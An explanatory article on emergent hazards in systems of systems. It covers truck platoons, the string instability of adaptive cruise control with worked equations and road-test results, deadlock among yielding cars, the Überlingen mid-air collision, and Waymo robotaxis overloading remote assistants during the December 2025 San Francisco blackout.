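# Emergent behaviour in systems of systems with AI components, and why safety claims need a defined operating environment

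## What systems of systems, emergent behaviour and safety cases are

A system of systems is a set of systems that interact to produce something none of them produces alone. Each member, called a constituent system, can work by itself and has its own management. The idea developed in defence and has since spread to roads, power grids and hospitals. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, reports that defence still had the largest share of the field's IEEE papers from 2021 to 2023, at 18.5%, followed by transport at 13.1%.

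A platoon of trucks on a motorway is a small example of a system of systems. Several trucks follow a lead truck very closely, mostly driving themselves, and short-range radio coordinates their movements. The short gaps reduce air resistance and save fuel. The trucks come from different makers and belong to different owners, and any of them can leave and carry its load alone. Axelsson, who worked on platoon safety with the Swedish truck industry, points out that nobody owns the platoon. Every safety rule for it needs the agreement of firms that also have other plans for their trucks. The fuel saving and much of the danger exist only while the trucks drive together. Even a truck with good brakes and a working radio can be too close to the one in front.

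### Maier's criteria

Taken literally, the phrase "system of systems" covers almost every system. A personal computer, for example, consists of a disk drive, a screen and a processor, each of which is also a system. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) therefore proposes two tests. Operational independence means that each member can still do useful work for its own customers when the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that the members actually run separately, with their own purchasing and management, and at least partly for their own ends. A platoon of trucks passes both tests, but a missile fails the first because its motor and sensor are no use to anyone separately.

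Maier deliberately left size and distance out of his definition. An air defence network with one buyer and one command is an ordinary system, whether it fits on one warship or covers hundreds of square miles. If its radars and missile batteries have separate owners who can and do run them separately, it is a system of systems, even on one ship.

Later writers usually credit Maier with five marks, adding geographic distribution, emergent behaviour and evolutionary development to the two kinds of independence. SEBoK calls the five characteristics, not criteria, and keeps the two kinds of independence as the deciding ones. Soyez, Morvan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems*, illustrate all five with driverless vehicles that move containers around a port:

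- Each vehicle carries its own store of energy (operational independence).
- The fleet on a quay decides for itself how to share out the jobs it receives (managerial independence).
- Vehicles exchange information but no energy. When two of them couple together to carry a 40-foot container, they stop counting as separate members (geographic distribution).
- No single vehicle could do all the port's transport. If one could, there would be no reason to build the larger system (emergence).
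- A vehicle that can no longer finish a job reports this, and the fleet gives the job to another (evolution, in the sense that the whole adapts as its members change).

The port is a weaker example of a system of systems than the platoon because a central operator controls all the vehicles, but it still shows the less decisive characteristics in practice.

Projects that pass only one of the two tests tend to run into trouble. Maier's example was the International Space Station, then under construction. Its management was independent because separate national agencies were building the parts, but the parts could do little without each other, and the station relied on one Russian component to keep it in orbit. The organisation in charge had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all, and depending on a member that nobody can command is also a safety problem.

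### Who has authority over the members

Maier sorted systems of systems into three types, directed, collaborative and virtual, according to how much control a central manager has. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) adds a fourth type, acknowledged, and most of the military programmes the guide drew on were of this type.

| Type | Who has authority over the members | Example |
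|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose. Members can work alone but normally follow the centre. | An air defence network under one military command |
| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, goals and money, but the members' owners keep their own goals and budgets and must agree to any change. | Most of the programmes behind the 2008 guide |
| Collaborative | Nobody can compel a member. Members agree on a purpose, and the leading ones can refuse service to those who break the rules. | The Internet |
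| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose. | The World Wide Web, or a national economy |

By this scheme the platoon is collaborative, while the road around it, with its private cars, ambulances and traffic signals, is closer to virtual. Maier put intelligent transport systems on the border between the two, because no organisation controlled the relevant American standards and the participants would often have conflicting purposes. SEBoK notes that most real systems of systems combine several types and that the mix can change over time. The Internet, for example, began as a directed system under a US defence agency.

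The distinction between directed and collaborative systems matters for safety because it affects which protections a designer can rely on. The designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require a member to act against its own interest, but Maier thought it unlikely that anyone could induce a member of a collaborative system to do so. Suppose a platoon's safety depends on the rear truck dropping back in heavy rain and giving up its fuel saving. A fleet's sole owner can order this, but competing hauliers would need an agreement and probably some incentive, so a safety analysis that assumes they will obey would be wrong. Maier made the general point that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe and count on cooperation that will not reliably occur.

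Some systems of systems have no designer. SEBoK describes "accidental" ones, which people recognise only once they become significant for some reason. That reason could well be an accident, and until then probably nobody will have looked for hazards in the combination.

### What "emergent" means

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues define a phenomenon of the whole as emergent if it is "of a new kind" compared with anything the parts show in isolation. The fuel saved by a platoon of trucks is emergent because it depends on how the trucks are arranged and no truck has it alone, whereas the platoon's weight is just the sum of the trucks' weights. Emergent behaviour arises from interaction, and it counts as emergent whether or not anyone can explain it.

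Deadlock in ordinary software is a clear example of emergent behaviour. Suppose a program in a seat-reservation system must hold two locks to finish a sale, one on the money and one on the seat. Type A programs take the money lock first, and type B programs take the seat lock first. Any number of programs of the same type can run together without trouble. If the two types are mixed, an A program may at some point hold the money lock while a B program holds the seat lock, and each then waits for ever for the other. This can happen even though the programs and hardware have no faults and neither type halts for ever when run without the other. Engineers have been able to explain deadlock fully since about 1970, but they still cannot always predict when it will happen, because it can depend on which of two programs reaches a lock first.

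For safety purposes, it helps to classify emergent behaviour by whether people want it and whether they foresaw it. Kopetz and colleagues use the four resulting categories, and all but one (wanted but unforeseen) matter here. Some emergent behaviour is the reason for building the system, such as a platoon's fuel saving or the number of containers a port fleet moves in a day. Other emergent behaviour is unwanted but foreseeable, such as deadlock, which students now learn about and design rules prevent. The dangerous kind is both unwanted and unforeseen. The chapter's example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes as human and automated traders reacted to prices that their own trades were moving. Six years later there was still no conclusive account of the sequence, partly because nobody had a precise record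 of the order of events.

Behaviour moves between these cells as people learn, as deadlock did once it was no longer a mystery. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) makes the related point that surprise depends on what the observer already knows, so a phenomenon can surprise one engineer but not another. Axelsson would include the observer in any account of emergence, whereas Kopetz and colleagues want a definition that does not depend on one. The two views fit together well enough for safety work, because whether a behaviour arises from interaction depends on the system, while whether it is unforeseen depends on the people who analysed it, who may have missed something they could have found. *Emergence*, by Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, distinguishes unexpected properties that were predictable but not considered from those that do not follow from the properties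 of the parts at all.

Writers use "weak" and "strong" emergence differently. For Axelsson, weak emergence is behaviour that takes at least a simulation to work out from the parts, and traffic flow is probably an example. Strong emergence is behaviour that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle, and philosophers dispute whether it exists. Traffic jams and crowded ports don't require strong emergence in this sense. Axelsson warns that when a simulation would take longer than the project has, engineers must treat weak emergence as if it were strong and reason about the whole without deriving its behaviour from the parts. Adcock and colleagues use "strong" for any behaviour discovered only through simulation, testing or operation.

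### Hazards, risks and safety cases

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (Axelsson, 2020) follows earlier work in separating single-system hazards, which belong to one member, from emergent hazards, which come from the interaction between members. Failed brakes are a single-system hazard, and the truck's owner is responsible for them. A gap between two trucks that is too short for their particular braking abilities is an emergent hazard, and in a collaborative or virtual system it may not be clear who is responsible for it, if anyone.

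Risk brings in uncertainty. The general ISO definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which oddly counts good luck as a risk. Axelsson narrows it to negative effects and gives a risk statement a fixed form with three parts:

*A loss occurs* if *the system is in a hazardous state* when *an environmental condition applies*.

In Axelsson's example, a pedestrian walks into the road in front of a car, the brakes fail, and the pedestrian is hurt. The injury requires both the brake failure and the pedestrian in the road, so a risk statement with no environmental condition is incomplete. Besides injury, Axelsson lists property damage, leaked information, financial harm and mission failure as losses.

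A safety case is harder to make for a system of systems, because the operating environment depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. A system's operating environment is everything outside it that affects its safety, including people, weather, infrastructure and other systems. The maker of one truck treats the truck ahead as part of the environment, while someone analysing the whole platoon counts both trucks as part of the system and treats the icy road and a car that cuts in as the environment. Both analyses are legitimate, but they produce different lists of risks. A danger that arises from the interaction between two trucks can be missing from both makers' lists if each maker assumes the other's truck will operate safely.

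Axelsson observes that the risks of a whole system of systems are usually unprecedented, so nobody has data on how often they occur, and that guessing at probabilities often does more harm than good. But Axelsson concedes that without numbers, analysts have no principled way to decide which of a very long list of risks deserves attention first.

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

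An AI component is a part that learned its behaviour from data, whereas conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A common example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. For a truck platoon, it might limit driving to motorways, set a top speed and a maximum number of trucks, and allow rain but not ice.

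Intended use is the purpose, users and conditions that the maker specifies for a product, such as hauling freight on public roads with a trained driver on board.

Under ISO 26262, developers identify hazards early and must show in the safety case that they have dealt with each one. But Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat point out in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* that the standard covers only individual vehicles. They worked on an automated quarry, where driverless haulers carry crushed rock and work alongside a human-operated excavator and wheel loader. They warn that engineers who reuse one quarry's safety argument at another may miss hazards, because machines, workflows and weather differ between sites.

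A truck with a complete safety case can therefore join a platoon that has none. Axelsson proposes analysing the platoon as a whole first, then translating the results into requirements on each truck, which its maker can handle with ISO 26262 in the usual way. The engineering looks fairly conventional. It will probably be harder to get competing manufacturers to agree on the requirements, and to keep to them when a later software update changes how one of the trucks brakes.

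## How subsystems that are safe alone become hazardous together

The distinction between single-system and emergent hazards goes back to *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a master's thesis on missile defence at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Redmond defines an accident as an uncontrolled release of energy that does damage, and reasons that connecting systems adds no new source of energy. Connected systems can therefore cause only the accidents that their members could already cause, but those accidents can happen in new ways. For example, a destroyer armed with cruise missiles can always hit the wrong target through a mistake on board. Once a surveillance aircraft supplies its targets, the destroyer can also hit the wrong one because the aircraft sent bad coordinates.

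### Redmond's classes of emergent hazard

Redmond sorts emergent hazards into reconfiguration, integration and interoperability hazards. Most are integration hazards, which can arise through an interface, proximity or a shared resource.

- Reconfiguration hazards arise while a system of systems changes from one arrangement to another. Suppose two command centres can control the same interceptor missile. One puts it into a maintenance state. The other detects an attack, takes over the missile without knowing about the maintenance, and tries to launch it.
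- In an interface hazard, one system passes a failure or a partial performance to another over a defined connection. Redmond's example is the shooting down of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq by two US Air Force F-15s. A radar aircraft had identified the helicopters as friendly, but what reached the F-15 pilots by radio was that the contact was unidentified. (Redmond notes that there were other causes too.)
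- In a proximity hazard, one system harms another without any defined connection, because the two are close together. Hot gas from a rocket can damage whatever is behind it, and a strong transmitter can corrupt a neighbour's data signals.
- A resource hazard occurs when systems share something and there is too little of it, or when two of them claim the same part. Drones over one area may need more radio bandwidth than exists, and a drone that loses its link may become uncontrollable. An automated air traffic system might give two aircraft the same block of airspace.
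- In an interoperability hazard, the receiver reads a message differently from how the sender meant it. Some systems measure bearings from true north, some from magnetic north and some from due east. A bearing of zero is a correct message in all three, and it points a missile in three different directions.

Interface and interoperability hazards both involve messages, but by Redmond's definitions an interface hazard starts with a failure inside a member system, whereas an interoperability hazard can occur without any failure. For example, if only one of two identical systems has received a software update, the same command may produce two different responses, each correct for its version.

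Hazards from shared resources can appear without any change to the design. Axelsson points out that a communication channel with spare capacity can become a bottleneck as more systems join, and the hazard then appears suddenly. The shared resource can also be people, such as the remote assistants who help a fleet of robotaxis.

The classification is useful as a checklist, but it has two limits. Redmond's focus on energy suits missiles better than traffic. A row of stopped vehicles that keeps a fire engine from reaching a fire releases no energy, but it causes harm that a single stopped vehicle might not have caused. The classes also describe how a hazard passes from one system to another, but not how much it grows on the way. Calculating that growth requires some mathematics, and cars following each other on a motorway are probably the best-studied case.

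### How a line of stable cars amplifies a disturbance

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance feature that measures the gap to the car ahead, usually by radar, and accelerates or brakes to keep a chosen distance. It reacts to the movement of the car ahead, not to any message from it. A speed disturbance that grows from car to car is therefore closest to what Redmond calls a proximity hazard, and it can happen while every car in the line is working normally.

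Most ACC systems aim for a constant time gap, *h*, so that the distance they want is proportional to speed. A simple model of such a car is:

acceleration = k₁(gap − h × own speed) + k₂(speed of car ahead − own speed)

The k₁ term corrects the distance and the k₂ term corrects the difference in speed. Larger values of k₁ and k₂ produce a stronger reaction. This example uses k₁ = 0.1 per second squared, k₂ = 0.3 per second and h = 1.5 seconds.

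Let *u* be the amount by which the speed of the car ahead differs from a steady cruising speed, and let *v* be the same for the follower. The gap changes at the rate u − v, so differentiating the equation once removes the gap:

v″ + (k₁h + k₂)v′ + k₁v = k₂u′ + k₁u

If the car ahead holds its speed, the right-hand side is zero and the equation becomes that of a damped spring. Its coefficients are positive, so any deviation dies away, and in this sense each car is stable alone.

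Now suppose that the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular wave with angular frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period. The follower settles into a wave with the same period but a different size. The ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's is the gain, and putting the wave into the equation gives:

gain² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁h + k₂)²ω²)

The disturbance does not grow if the top of this fraction is no larger than the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling k₁² and dividing by ω² turns that requirement into:

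ω² + k₁²h² + 2k₁k₂h − 2k₁ ≥ 0

The requirement is hardest to meet for very slow waves, where ω² is close to zero. For it to hold at every frequency, the remaining terms must be at least zero by themselves, and dividing them by k₁ gives the final condition:

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2

Engineers call a line of cars string stable if it meets this condition. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a general condition for car-following models that reduces to the same inequality.

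With the example values, the left-hand side is 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, well below 2. Waves with a period longer than about 21 seconds grow from car to car, and shorter ones shrink. The worst period is about 32 seconds, where the gain is about 1.08. The people in any one car would probably not notice an 8% increase, but it compounds with each car. If the lead car's speed swings by 5 km/h either way, the tenth follower's swings by 10.6 km/h, and in the model the twentieth's would swing by more than 22 km/h.

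When the car ahead slows down, the follower stays faster for a moment and loses some of its gap. It needs a smaller gap at the new, lower speed, so losing some distance is acceptable. If it reacts too gently, it loses more than that and can regain the distance only by driving more slowly than the car ahead. The car behind it then faces a bigger slowdown than the original one.

A longer time gap helps because the follower has more distance to spare. At h = 3 seconds the sum is 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7 and disturbances die out. The threshold is about 2.4 seconds, which is above the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues quote from the international ACC standard, ISO 15622. A 3-second gap also uses a lot of road, about 83 metres at 100 km/h compared with about 42 metres for a 1.5-second gap. The other option is to make the follower react more strongly to speed differences. Roughly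 doubling k₂ would stabilise the line at 1.5 seconds but make the ride less comfortable.

This model assumes that cars are identical, measure everything instantly and deliver exactly the acceleration the formula specifies. It leaves out hills, lane changes, limits on braking and emergency brakes. Of these simplifications, the absence of delay probably matters most. For slow waves, a delay in measuring the car ahead acts roughly like a shorter time gap, and with the example values a delay of 0.6 seconds makes even the 3-second setting fail, though only just.

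### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Early simulations predicted that adaptive cruise control (ACC) would reduce congestion. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues review, congestion almost disappeared when 20% of cars had a suitable controller. The researchers in those studies assumed their own controller designs because manufacturers do not publish theirs.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a programme of speed changes. The researchers fitted the model above, with a measurement delay and a fixed standstill distance added, to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen combinations of car and gap setting were string unstable by a wide margin. Even without the delay,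 the fitted values put k₁h² + 2k₂h between about 0.3 and 0.9, while stability requires at least 2.

In a test of this result with real cars, seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on its shortest setting. The lead car slowed quickly to 44 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one before it. By the last car, the 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph. That car fell below the minimum speed for its ACC, which switched off and left the human driver in control. A simulation with the fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, so the model underestimated the effect in this test.

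The traffic problem starts to look like a safety problem at the handover. The last driver had to take over during the hardest braking in the line, which began as a mild slowdown seven cars ahead. A test with one leader and one follower can reveal the cause, as the fitted models did. It cannot produce that situation, because the eighth car's operating environment includes six other cars with the same controller.

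Later tests mostly found the same instability, including two that Korbmacher and colleagues review. Ciuffo's team observed it in ten ACC cars on a Hungarian proving ground in 2021. Knoop's team drove seven cars with ACC and lane centring for almost 500 km on public roads in 2019, and found that lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial ACC is not string stable. They attribute this to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond.

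*Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports on three cars with advanced driver assistance, driven for about 3,000 km in Germany in November 2023. One of them never settled to a constant speed, even behind a leader travelling at a steady speed. Over 40 stretches of motorway, its speed oscillated by about 0.9 metres per second either way, with a period of 27 seconds. Strictly speaking, this is a single-system defect, since the oscillation arose without any disturbance from the car ahead. It was trivial for that car, because removing it would have saved only about 1% of its fuel.

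On the road, the car following that one failed to damp the oscillation. In simulated lines of 20 vehicles whose leader oscillated in this way, typical acceleration more than doubled, the disturbance at the back grew noticeably, and traffic flow fell by 1.5%. Donà and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may exaggerate the effect, because real systems probably ignore very small changes in the leader's speed. Still, the example controller above would amplify an oscillation with a 27-second period by about 7% per car.

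Wang and Wu (2026) suggest in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* that the drawbacks of ACC may not extend to electric cars, because electric motors deliver torque more smoothly and can brake by recovering energy. *Investigating the car-following behavior of electric vehicles with one-pedal driving* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a flat, quiet stretch of highway in Georgia, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E and two Kia Niro EVs followed a Lexus that repeatedly changed speed. With ACC on, speed variation still generally grew from the second car to the fourth. Speed variation was usually lower, or about the same, in one-pedal mode, in which the car brakes by recovering energy as soon as the driver releases the accelerator.

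That is encouraging for electric cars, but the test was small. The researchers discarded two of its eight ACC runs because one car had apparently been on the wrong gap setting or its GPS was off.

It is much clearer that ACC amplifies disturbances than that it is worse than human drivers. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that it is worse. In their experiment, 25 people drove in a line in Hefei, China, and small speed changes faded instead of forming waves. They suggest that people leave disproportionately more room above a certain speed, and that this extra room absorbs disturbances. In a simulated line of ACC cars, similar small changes grew into six distinct bands of slow traffic. In matched simulations, this kind of amplification was associated with fuel use 2.7 to 5 times as high.

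But the comparison is between real people and simulated machines. Zhou and colleagues had no long line of ACC cars to measure, so they simulated one with parameters from Gunter's group. Other experiments with people had different results. In a 2008 experiment, Sugiyama's team had 22 people drive round a circular track, and a jam formed with no obstacle or outside disturbance. In the Georgia test, the students who drove the electric cars by hand also amplified disturbances, with the third car's speed varying more than the second's in all eight comparisons. Gunter and colleagues had warned that ACC might still be better than human driving. The evidence does not settle which is better, and the answer probably depends on speed, gap setting and who is driving.

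Automation can also make traffic more stable. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a test by Milanés and Shladover in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC but string stable when they also exchanged data by radio. They describe another test, by Stern's team, in which a single controlled car with a long time gap visibly smoothed the flow of 21 cars on a ring. But radio links require manufacturers to agree on what to send, and a driver who chooses a long gap mostly benefits the people behind. Maier expected these difficulties in systems where nobody can give orders.

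### Deadlock among vehicles that yield

Vehicles can also bring each other to a complete stop, even if no disturbance grows. Each waits for the other to move, like the two seat-reservation programs that each hold a lock the other needs.

Four driverless cars could reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each side, all intending to drive straight on. The crossroads has no lights or signs, and the law requires each car to give way to traffic from its right.

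1. The car from the south has the car from the east on its right, so it waits.
2. The car from the east has the car from the north on its right, so it waits too.
3. The car from the north waits for the car from the west.
4. The car from the west waits for the car from the south, which is already waiting.

A second later, every car's sensors show the same scene, and every car keeps waiting. Each is obeying the law and none will hit anything, but all four will stay there until something outside the rule intervenes. Each car holds up the one on its left by waiting at its line, and no car can detect from its own position that the waiting goes all the way round. If any one of the four were removed, the other three would clear the junction in turn.

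Human drivers solve this by waving one another through. An engineer might add a timer so that a car moves off after waiting five seconds. If all four cars have the same timer, they all start together, detect each other, brake and begin to wait again. Engineers call this a livelock, because the cars keep acting but make no progress. Timers with random lengths would usually break the tie. A fixed order of priority or a controller at the junction would also work, as long as all the cars accept it.

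Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that even if designers show that every agent, such as a self-driving car, is safe individually, they cannot assume that a large group of agents is free of deadlock or livelock. In the paper's example, a car strictly puts its own progress first, without enough regard for the traffic around it, and contributes to a jam or deadlock in a crowded street. Cars can therefore block each other by yielding too readily, as at the polite crossroads, or by not yielding enough, and it is hard to tell which is happening by inspecting one car.

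Sifakis offers an argument rather than an experiment. The same article helps explain why the argument works by distinguishing constraints that an agent must always respect, such as never colliding, from targets that it has to reach, such as a destination. Constraints prevent bad outcomes but do not guarantee progress. A parked car meets the constraint against colliding, and so do four cars stuck at a crossroads. Proving that each car will never hit anything therefore does not show that the group will keep moving.

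Requiring each car to guarantee progress does not fully solve this, because each guarantee has to depend on the other cars. "This car will cross once the road on its right is clear" is true of all four cars at the crossroads. Somebody must also show that the road will become clear, which depends on the junction and everyone using it. Sifakis thinks that one central coordinator for a large system would be too slow and too vulnerable to failure, while full decentralisation makes the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. He favours a partial hierarchy that leaves local groups some freedom.

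Whether a deadlock is dangerous depends on where it happens. Four stuck cars that would be a nuisance on a quiet estate are a hazard outside a fire station or across a railway line.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The 2004 report by the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation describes two safety systems that gave contradictory instructions.

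One was air traffic control. The other was TCAS, equipment on board each aircraft that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If it calculates that two aircraft may collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It works independently of the controllers, so it can still help when they miss something.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated the instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided just below 35,000 feet.

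Both TCAS units worked as designed. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it.

Not everything was working, however. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation. The main telephone system and a visual collision warning were out of service because of maintenance work. The immediate causes the investigators identified included the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the TCAS advice.

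But the investigators also found a cause that was not any individual's error. The international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and company manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS. Either policy could have worked if everyone in the same airspace had shared it. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise.

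The accident does not fit neatly into Redmond's classification. It is closest to an interoperability hazard, but nobody misread a message. Both crews understood "climb" and "descend", but they differed on which instruction took priority, and neither message contained that information.

### What the mechanisms have in common

All of these cases depend on coupling, where what one member does changes what another has to do. The coupling may not appear in any interface document. A radar that measures the gap ahead couples a car to the one in front, even if their makers have never worked together, and a crossroads couples everyone who arrives at it.

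Feedback determines whether the effect fades, persists or grows. On a motorway, each ACC car has its own feedback loop that corrects its gap and passes the overshoot to the car behind. At the crossroads, the loop runs through all four cars and keeps them stationary. Over Überlingen, the more each aircraft descended, the longer the other remained in its way.

Delay makes feedback worse because members correct for a situation that has already changed. It shortens the effective time gap between cars, and it left the Zurich controller repeating an instruction that TCAS had superseded. But hazards can also arise without delay. The four cars at the crossroads would block each other even if they could sense and react instantly.

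Incompatible assumptions are harder to measure than delay. The designer of a yielding car assumes that somebody else will go first. An ACC system tuned for comfort behind a single leader relies on mild slowdowns ahead, but slowdowns are no longer mild at the back of a long line. One crew over Überlingen gave priority to TCAS and the other to the controller. Each assumption is reasonable for one system, and testing that system alone would usually not contradict it. An engineer can compare the assumptions only if each system's owner has written them down.

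## A shared resource overloaded: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, people who answer driverless cars' requests for guidance. A large fleet shares a small group of assistants, which can lead to what Redmond calls a resource hazard. One occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and some stopped in the road while they waited.

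### From the substation fire to the withdrawal of the fleet

The power cut began with a fire at a PG&E substation and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. The most detailed timeline is in Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Waymo detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can often cross without help. But sometimes a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits until somebody answers.

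Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) includes one early obstruction. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back, but only because its depots had lost power.

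At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the assistants fell behind. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The city's most serious cases occurred in the next hour. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when someone would move the car. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

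Firefighters also set out for a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m., and the city messaged robotaxi companies to keep their cars away from the area. A Waymo blocked one of the fire crews anyway. A dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Mayor Daniel Lurie may have influenced this decision. He said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

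Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, found that reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it spent on hold.

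Waymo's own count for the affected area, from noon to 11 p.m., is 1,593 stoppages among 829 cars, or nearly two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, in its summary of a city hearing in March 2026. (The same summary mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stoppages with cars.)

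Waymo points out that not all of these stoppages happened at dark signals. Some may have been due to congestion or other people's erratic driving. Waymo's public account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every stoppage that ended with the car driving on had been at a dark signal, at most about 22% of those crossings would have involved a two-minute wait. An engineer who reviewed the crossings one at a time would therefore have found mostly successes.

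### How the queue for help grew

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute or how long each took to answer, so the inputs in this example are invented. Ten assistants each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they can answer five a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends two a minute. Even if these arrive at random, fewer than one in a hundred would have to wait for a free assistant, according to Erlang C, a standard queueing formula.

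During the blackout, the fleet sends eight requests a minute. The ten assistants work as fast as before and clear five a minute, so the backlog grows by three cars a minute. After half an hour, 90 cars are waiting. The last of them waits 18 minutes while the assistants clear the queue at five a minute.

The delays also outlast the surge. If requests fall back to two a minute after that half hour, the assistants reduce the queue by only three cars a minute and need another half hour to clear it. A similar backlog may help explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, although some people probably reported cars that had stopped much earlier.

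So far the example leaves out the road. A car that waits at an intersection can block the cars behind it, and some of those are robotaxis that may then need help too. Suppose that every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. If *B* cars are waiting, the queue grows each minute by:

8 + B/50 − 5 = 3 + B/50

The queue now grows faster as it gets longer. About 123 cars are waiting after half an hour instead of 90, and about 348 after an hour instead of 180.

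With this feedback, the queue can keep growing even after the power returns. Ordinary requests then drop to two a minute, so the queue changes each minute by 2 + B/50 − 5. This is positive if more than 150 cars are waiting, which happens after about 35 minutes in the example. Beyond that point, the jam produces enough requests to keep the queue growing until somebody removes cars or brings in more assistants. The growth would eventually stop, because the fleet is finite and some jams clear by themselves. But under these assumptions, a company has a much easier job if it acts after 20 minutes rather than an hour.

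The assistants may also need longer for each request when an intersection is crowded. If ten assistants take three minutes per request instead of two, they clear 3.3 requests a minute. Even without the extra requests from blocked cars, 140 cars would then be waiting after half an hour, and the last one in line would wait 42 minutes.

There is some evidence that robotaxis blocked each other in San Francisco, but not enough to estimate how much this lengthened the queue. A quarter of the SFMTA's 42 incidents involved more than one driverless car, and a resident told Fortune about five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo listed waiting behind another stationary vehicle as a possible reason for a stoppage.

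### Why a cautious rule became hazardous

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a flooded street. Hundreds of cars are very unlikely to need help in the same half hour, so a small team can look after a large fleet. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the March hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

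A blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to ask for help. In the invented example, a fleet of 800 cars sends two requests a minute if each car asks once every 400 minutes, and eight a minute if each asks once every 100 minutes. The higher rate is enough to overwhelm ten assistants, even though a single car asking that often would hardly seem to be in trouble.

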